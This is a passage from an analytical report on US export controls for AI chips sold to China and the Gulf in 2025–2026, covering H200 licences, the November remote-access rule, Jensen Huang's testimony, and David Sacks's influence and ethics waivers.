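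Critics focused on the buyers. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. Together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips. McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the licences (Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026)). Some of the approved buyers joined the Pentagon list only after BIS had cleared their licences, which weakens the criticism in those cases. But BIS knew when it wrote the January rule that large Chinese technology companies might work with the military, and it chose to rely on exporters' assurances.

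Mast was also concerned that Nvidia's applications named Maginfra and New Matrix, two companies he called suspected "smuggling fronts". According to Inquisitr, The New York Times had found that they had empty offices and connections to companies under national security sanctions. Mast said it would be of "tremendous concern" if BIS had approved sales involving them, but he did not say that it had. The committee also said that Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application.

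BIS replied that several agencies take part in licensing decisions and that it had kept Congress informed of both refusals and approvals. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, thought BIS had shown restraint by approving only about one in four of the 3.4 million chips requested. That is fair as far as quantity goes, since the requests exceeded the three million chips McGuire had assumed in the forecast that most alarmed the hawks.

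### From approval to delivery

The BIS tables of May 11 marked the approved sales "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes. Two days later, Semafor reported that no H200s had been sold in China. Trump had just added Huang to his delegation for a trip to Beijing, which suggested that the two governments might try to resolve the impasse.

In November, however, Nvidia described "limited shipments" under the H200 programme, all legal and authorized by BIS. Both accounts can be right if deliveries began after mid-May. On November 17, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from H200 and related sales in China, according to Inquisitr.

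Nvidia did not say how many chips that was. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, it would be 80,000 to 96,000 H200s, about a tenth of the number BIS had approved for the two companies by May. The revenue was still 40 times what Nvidia had earned from the H20 under the August 2025 licences. The 25 percent tariff would have raised about $600 million if customs officials valued the chips at their sale price. Bloomberg's analysts had thought H200 sales could reach $10 billion a year if Beijing allowed them, and Nvidia sold at almost that rate for one quarter.

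The $2.4 billion would have been only about 2.5 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in July, which was $96.2 billion (Nvidia (2026)). Customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for about 9.5 percent of revenue, according to Inquisitr, so H200s made up only a minority of what they bought. The rest presumably included less powerful products, and may also have included chips for data centres outside China.

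American licensing delayed the sales for several months. Nvidia said the process took more than half a year and came with strict conditions. Patrick Moorhead, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, blamed Beijing more, saying it had not authorized imports. Beijing must have let some chips in for Nvidia to earn $2.4 billion, but it discouraged purchases in January, so Chinese companies would probably have bought more if they had been free to choose.

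In the same week as the committee's disclosure, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, although BIS had not withdrawn its licences. Nvidia made the announcement during the 11 days between Huang's resignation as chief executive and his return, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). It was the second time in 20 months that events in the United States had cut off Chinese buyers' supply of an Nvidia chip.

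### Purchases through subsidiaries abroad

While the two governments argued over H200s, Chinese companies may have been buying better chips through foreign subsidiaries. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, June 2026) reported that administration officials were worried that subsidiaries of companies such as Alibaba could have bought Blackwell servers without a licence in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. The officials also feared that Chinese companies had used the same loophole to have AI chips made at TSMC.

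Stanciuc traces the gap to the confusion that followed the end of the diffusion rule in May 2025. BIS issued its guidance on subsidiaries a year later, and a spokesperson said it was only clarifying requirements "that have been in place since 2023" (Tolomia, 2026).

If BIS is right that the requirement never lapsed, anyone who sold Blackwells to these subsidiaries without a licence broke the law. But some administration officials thought the sales might have been legal, and a seller could cite their doubts in its defence. It is unclear how many chips Chinese companies bought this way. If the number was large, it would help explain why they were in no hurry to buy H200s. It would also mean that the hasty end of the diffusion rule, which Sacks had called for, helped Chinese developers more than the H200 sales he later defended.

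### Megaspeed and the dispute inside the cabinet

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia's chips without buying them. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, runs data centres with advanced chips that Chinese companies use over the internet. Associated Press reports that American authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed also diverted restricted chips to China.

Megaspeed became a political problem in November 2026, when Huang resigned after admitting to an affair with one of its former executives. She is suspected of having links to Chinese intelligence, which Huang disputes. The suspicion matters for export policy because Huang had been the most effective lobbyist for selling chips to China, and John Moolenaar said he wanted to know whether she had influenced Nvidia's position. Huang's arguments for these sales were much the same as those Sacks and Howard Lutnick had made, and their merits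 don't depend on whether she influenced him.

The affair also made a cabinet quarrel public. Bessent said he was frustrated that Lutnick's Commerce Department had taken so long to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Lutnick and Huang agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee.

Despite his complaint, Bessent did not support a complete ban. On November 20, the day after Mast published the licence records, Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older chips to China needed no further limits. He was content with the H200 policy but wanted Commerce to act against companies that evaded the rules. Sacks had taken a similar position in April 2025, when he asked for fewer loopholes and more inspections.

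### The November rule on remote access

The new BIS rule on remote access appeared on November 16, days after Bessent's complaint. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the Huang scandal, but work on it had begun earlier. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* describes it as long expected by exporters and suggests issuing it could help the department answer its critics.

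Oddly, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publicly credited the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Lutnick still ran the licensing system, but the White House and the Treasury had taken over the drafting on this question.

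Only about 200 B300s, fewer than three full racks, would reach the rule's threshold of 12 million TPP. A company cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the chips over several sites, because BIS counts linked data centres as one. Morrison Foerster explains that the requirement also applies if a data centre starts with other customers and later turns to Chinese ones.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which gives BIS more leverage over companies that will need new Nvidia chips than over those that won't. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of past arrangements contestable, so a data centre owner might challenge them in court.

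One exemption could be hard to enforce. Chinese companies are still allowed to use chips abroad to run the recommendation systems of shopping sites and social media, according to Stan. The same chips can train language models. A company that used them for training would need a licence, but BIS would have to find out what the chips were running. The rule also requires monthly reports on exports to American-owned data centres in the five newly restricted countries. It tightens the checks that chip factories must make on their customers' designs, which addresses the officials' worry about chips made at TSMC.

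Together, the two 2026 measures addressed much of what Sacks's proposal to count server racks had left out. Their effect on Chinese developers will not be clear until at least February.

### Huang's testimony

On December 1, Huang again made the case for selling chips to China, in written remarks for a closed interview with two House committees. He wrote that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, and that the United States could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China", ABC News reported. He accepted that national security required some limits.

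Two days later Huang told senators that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Sacks had dismissed stories of chip smuggling as overblown in July 2025, a view that Huang's testimony makes hard to maintain. Huang apologized for falling short of the company's standards but said Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The lawmakers intended to continue their investigation.

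### How the forecasts turned out

The hawks' most alarming forecasts for the H200 assumed that millions of chips would reach China, which did not happen. The 80,000 to 96,000 chips that $2.4 billion might have bought would add between a fifth and a quarter to the supply CNAS expected China to make for itself in 2026. That is far less than the tripling CNAS had warned of if sales reached the cap. But the hawks had said their figures depended on the quantity sold, so a small effect from small sales does not refute them.

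They were more accurate about diversion and remote access. With the November rule, the Trump administration admitted that Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting chips in third countries, as ChinaTalk had warned. The smuggling charges and the Megaspeed investigation also suggest that the controls could be evaded, though neither has yet established how much computing power China gained.

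Sacks had hoped that selling older chips would take business from Huawei. Nvidia won $2.4 billion in sales over a few months and then gave them up. That is about 5 percent of the $50 billion a year at which Huang once valued the Chinese AI market. Chinese companies were using more domestic chips, according to a New York Times report that Semafor summarized in May. By then BIS had approved hundreds of thousands of chips, and Beijing was still pushing for self-sufficiency. These facts weaken a reply Sacks could make, that Chinese companies turned to domestic chips for lack of American competition while no H200s were reaching China.

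Sacks's remark in December 2025 that China was "rejecting" the H200 remained largely accurate for five months. Beijing then seems to have let in a limited number, the outcome that least supported his argument.

Huawei's actual chip output in 2026 is not yet clear, so it is impossible to say whether the White House's high forecast or the much lower outside estimates were right, and therefore whether Huawei could have supplied the buyers that Nvidia lost.

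The gap between Chinese and American models is better documented, but estimates differ. Sacks put it at three to six months in mid-2025 and six to nine months in June 2026. In December, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model that anyone can download, about three months behind the best public American models on general benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) gives a longer lag for cybersecurity. These comparisons exclude the stronger models that American developers have not released.

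Nvidia could cite the small gap of three to nine months as evidence that the controls failed. The hawks could answer that Chinese developers kept up partly by stockpiling, smuggling and renting American chips, and that the gap would be longer if the controls had worked as intended. The H200 sales do little to explain why the gap is small, because the first chips reached China in mid-2026 at the earliest and companies need months to install a large cluster and train a model on it. Any effect on Chinese models would show mainly in 2027.

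## How far Sacks caused the changes

Sacks could affect chip exports only by persuading the people who wrote the rules and issued the licences. He publicly defended most of the loosening, but that is weak evidence of influence, because an adviser may defend a decision he argued for, went along with or had no part in. Accounts of what he said in private are better evidence, but most come from anonymous sources.

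| Decision | Sacks's known part | Kind of evidence | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule dropped, May 2025 | Called for its end four days earlier | Public statement | Objections from Nvidia, Oracle and other companies; a compliance deadline on May 15 |
| Gulf agreements, May 2025 | Helped lead the talks; argued for almost unlimited sales | Press interviews, many anonymous; public statements | Trump's trip; pressure from his envoy Steve Witkoff; Gulf money |
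| H20 banned in April 2025, promised again in July | Defended both decisions; backed Jensen Huang in the Oval Office | Public statements; two anonymous people for the meeting | For the ban, DeepSeek and pressure from Congress; for the reversal, Huang's lobbying and possibly rare earths |
| 15 percent payment, August 2025 | None known | None | Trump's bargaining with Huang |
| Blackwell refused, October 2025 | None known | None for Sacks; anonymous officials for the others | Opposition from Marco Rubio, Jamieson Greer and Howard Lutnick; other concessions already on offer for rare earths |
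| H200 allowed, December 2025 | Backed the sale | Public statement; press reports | Huang's lobbying; China's refusal of the H20; the trade truce; officials' belief that Huawei had caught up |

Sacks's part in ending the diffusion rule is hard to separate from everyone else's. Bloomberg's headline attributed his call to the Trump administration, so he may have been announcing a decision others had already made. The rule's deadline would have forced the administration to choose that week, regardless of who was advising it.

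Sacks signed the introduction to the AI Action Plan of July 2025 with Michael Kratsios and Marco Rubio. The plan's export packages follow Sacks's argument that American technology should become the world's standard, but the plan does not show which of the three persuaded the others.

### The Gulf agreements

Sacks's influence was probably greatest on the Gulf agreements. According to The New York Times's sources, he argued in meetings before the Emirati deal for a position that other officials opposed. The result was close to what he wanted, which was a very large number of chips with much of the security detail left for later. Some negotiators complained that his enthusiasm had weakened their leverage, so they evidently thought his opinion mattered.

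Some agreement would probably have come without Sacks, because Trump was about to visit the region and Witkoff wanted a deal in time for the trip. Sacks more likely affected its size and the decision to postpone the security guarantees. Even this is uncertain, because the White House says he joined the negotiations only in May, and the officials who lost the argument to him have a reason to exaggerate his role.

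After Sacks won that argument, the Commerce Department still took six months to approve G42's first 35,000 chips. He had no vote on the licence.

### The H20 ban and the Blackwell refusal

The government banned H20 sales less than three months after Sacks took up his post. His podcast remarks suggest that he supported the ban, which would mean he had changed his position by July, when he backed Huang's case. If he instead opposed the ban in private, he failed to stop it. Either way, he was not steadily pushing the administration towards selling to China.

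The Edge Singapore reported that by late October, Nvidia's argument that exports to China would hurt Huawei had "taken hold" with some officials, including Sacks, while many others still saw a serious security threat. Nvidia may therefore have influenced Sacks on China as much as he influenced the administration. He probably needed little persuading, because he had been making the same argument about other countries since May.

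A nearly united cabinet got the Blackwell sales refused, even though Trump had been interested in them. Wei and colleagues called the outcome a victory for Rubio and the other advisers over Huang. Sacks's advice is not known. His rule against selling China the best chips could have supported either a refusal or a sale of the weakened B30A, so the refusal cannot be counted as a defeat for him.

The October refusal also affected what Trump approved in December. Some officials saw the H200 as a compromise after Nvidia pushed to sell a version of Blackwell, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in an article carried by Advisor Perspectives. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) reports that the officials weighing the sale considered the views of national security hawks. The hawks did not stop the H200 sale, but they helped set the limit on what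 China could buy.

### Huang, Lutnick and Trump

Two weeks before the H200 announcement, Lutnick said that Trump would make the final decision and was hearing from "lots of different advisers" (Bloomberg, *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says*, 2025). Lutnick later told CNBC that Trump and Huang had met more than a dozen times to discuss selling the H200 to China, according to Gill's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Spoke To Trump*. Lutnick had an interest in presenting the choice as the president's own, and his count of the meetings may be inexact. But Huang clearly had access to Trump, whom he met on December 3, five days before the announcement. He also met Republican senators that day (Brown, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*, 2025).

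Huang therefore did not need Sacks to carry messages to the president, but Sacks could argue for selling to China from inside the White House. Huang's company would receive the money from those sales. Trump might have given the argument more weight when it came from his own adviser, who had hosted a $12 million fundraiser for him in San Francisco before the 2024 election, according to SFist (2025).

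After the decision, Sacks described taking market share from Huawei as "part of our calculation". That suggests he took part in the deliberations, or at least wanted to speak for those who had. It does not show that Trump would have decided differently without him.

Trump had his own reasons to please Beijing. The two governments were still settling the details of rare-earth licences in December, and China had not yet bought all the American farm goods it had promised, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia Wins Approval to Sell H200 Chips to China*. As part of the autumn truce, Trump had suspended for a year a rule that extended American technology restrictions to more Chinese companies. He was therefore already willing to trade away export controls, and Sacks's argument about market share cannot explain the suspension, which did not depend on Nvidia winning customers from Huawei.

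Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution, a former diplomat, thought Trump cared more about opportunities for American business and avoiding conflict with China than about superiority in AI. If Hass is right, Sacks gave Trump a strategic argument for something he was already inclined to do. The argument could still have mattered, since it helps a president to have a security case for the sale when members of his own party object on security grounds.

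### Chip policy after he left

The loosening did not slow at first after Sacks left in March 2026, as it should have if he had been the main force behind it. BIS had approved almost 880,000 chips for China by May 11, and in July it removed most licensing requirements for the Emirates' largest buyers. This is only moderate evidence that the policy could continue without him, because officials may have been carrying out plans made while he was there.

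Three times in 2026, in May, in August and on November 5, Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*. Their sources said Lutnick held it up each time. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, also resisted. The account rests on six unnamed people who heard the discussions or were briefed on them.

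On November 5, Lutnick met Rubio, Greer, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in the Situation Room. The others wanted controls, particularly on the Singapore company Megaspeed. When Lutnick said he needed to check with the president, they all went to the Oval Office that afternoon. Lutnick warned that the controls would start a trade war with China. Trump called Elon Musk, who sided with the majority, and then told the officials to go ahead. Outside the room, Lutnick offered to develop options and come back.

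A Commerce Department spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other allegations. The remote-access rule came out 11 days after the meeting.

If the account is accurate, a Commerce Secretary could delay restrictions for months after the president had approved them, without needing an AI czar's support. Caputo and Curi also credit Huang with largely convincing both Trump and Lutnick that selling less powerful chips was good for national security. Sacks and Lutnick mostly defended the same China policy during Sacks's last eight months in office, so it is difficult to say how much either man contributed.

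The telephone call to Musk, however, suggests that Sacks could easily have had more influence than his job description implies. Trump wanted Musk's opinion before deciding, even though Musk ran no department with a say over exports. The dismissals at the National Security Council in 2025 had also left fewer White House staff to argue the opposing case, although the cabinet was able to argue it in October 2025 and again in November 2026.

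Sworn testimony may eventually settle some of this. At Huang's Senate hearing on December 3, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that one of the main questions was "why our government let him" put profit ahead of security (Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman (2026)) reports that the committee has authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17. It also reports Huang's testimony that Trump called him twice during his brief absence from Nvidia, which is further evidence that the two men dealt with each other directly.

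### The ethics waivers and the Times investigation

On November 30, 2025, eight days before the H200 announcement, The New York Times published an investigation of Sacks's investments under the headline "Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends". The five reporters concluded that he had "positioned himself to personally benefit" from his post, which he denied, as Shontell (2025) recounts in *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?*

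Federal law makes it a crime for government employees to work on particular matters in which they have a financial interest. The official who appointed them can waive the ban after judging the interest "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect their work. The White House granted Sacks two such waivers in March 2025. The first, dated March 5, covered policies affecting the digital-asset industry in general. According to The Lever, it came a month after Trump fired the director of the Office of Government Ethics, the agency that oversees these rules. The second, dated March 31, covered AI and is the one relevant to chip exports.

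The AI waiver relied on the small size of the holdings, less than 2 percent of Sacks's assets. But Shontell puts his net worth at about $2 billion, and 2 percent of that is still about $40 million.

The Times found far more AI in Sacks's portfolio than the waiver suggests. According to Gizmodo, the Times counted 708 technology investments that Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, still held, with 449 of them (63 percent) in companies with ties to AI. The Times also pointed to 438 holdings classed as software or hardware companies even though they were enthusiastic about AI.

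Much of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as an AI company. Axios (2025) described a White House memo, posted that June, on the sale of Sacks's holdings in companies that build the main AI models or run very large data centres. The Times's count was much broader. By 2025 many software companies had some tie to AI, so the broad count includes firms that export policy would barely touch. The narrow count leaves out start-ups whose value depends heavily on the AI boom. Neither count shows how much the stakes were worth.

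Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, called Sacks's waivers "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to an advance presidential pardon (Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025)). She said they lacked the rigorous analysis needed to ensure that policy served the public. The advocacy group Public Citizen called on Sacks to resign (*David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*).

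Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of investments and that the job had cost him money. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflict among his firm's investments. The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict of* (2025) reports that his lawyers accused the Times of ignoring ethics guidance and relying on debunked allegations. The Times stood by its reporting. When the paper had asked earlier about the Emirati agreement, the White House said Sacks had no financial interest in it.

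Weiss (2025) reported in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings by March 2025, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks himself. But selling crypto does not reduce a conflict of interest over AI, and giving up some profits does not rule out gains from the holdings he kept.

### What chip sales could have done for his holdings

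Sacks could have profited most directly from wider exports by owning part of a chipmaker or of a company building data centres abroad. He sold his stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI, all of which BIS later allowed to receive chips in the Emirates without a licence. The sales removed an obvious conflict of interest, though it is unclear whether he had completed them before the Gulf agreements of May 2025.

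Many of the remaining companies probably had too little to do with the chip trade to gain much from it. Craft's investments include Replit, an AI coding start-up, and Anduril, a defence contractor, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). Replit needs computing power, directly or through the models it uses, so its costs could rise if chips that American companies want go to the Gulf or China instead.

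Replit and similar companies could still benefit if Sacks's strategy worked, because countries that build on American chips and models may also buy American software, and the administration's export packages include applications. But any gain would be slow, and Craft's companies would share it with the rest of the industry. Sacks's portfolio is easier to connect to the Times's broader claim, that his policies as a whole favoured AI companies, than to the sale of H20s or H200s to China.

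Craft's relations with its early Gulf investors, the Saudi and Abu Dhabi state funds, are harder to dismiss. Venture firms have to keep raising money, so a large investor's goodwill could be valuable to Craft even if none of its current holdings rose in price. A waiver based on the size of Sacks's AI holdings does not measure that goodwill. There is no public evidence that either fund promised him anything. Craft also had a stake, since sold, in the crypto company BitGo. That stake linked Sacks indirectly to the Emirati investment in World Liberty's stablecoin but gave him no share in the chip sales.

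Financial interest is a poor explanation for Sacks's position in April 2025, when he defended a ban that cost Nvidia billions of dollars. It also doesn't determine whether he was right to argue later for selling the H20. Huawei's limited capacity to make chips casts doubt on that argument regardless of his investments. Steve Bannon, one of his fiercest critics on the right, told NPR that his "bigger problem" was with Sacks's judgment.

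Shontell argues that some conflict is worth accepting to get advisers who understand the technology. Sacks told her that Washington's think-tank specialists "don't have a feel for how the technology industry really works". His explanation of memory bandwidth in April showed useful expertise. But that knowledge had led him to support restricting the H20, and he did not explain in July why bandwidth no longer mattered.

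A conflict of interest matters more when others have to trust the adviser's judgment. Sacks told colleagues that security guarantees could wait until after the Emirati deal, and he said publicly that the Gulf states would honour their promises. Nobody could check those judgments at the time, so it was reasonable to ask what he or his firm might gain. A letter to the ethics office, posted on the Senate Banking Committee's website, complained that his financial disclosure form was not public, so the facts behind the crypto waiver could not be verified. The percentages in the AI waiver were just as hard to check without the form.
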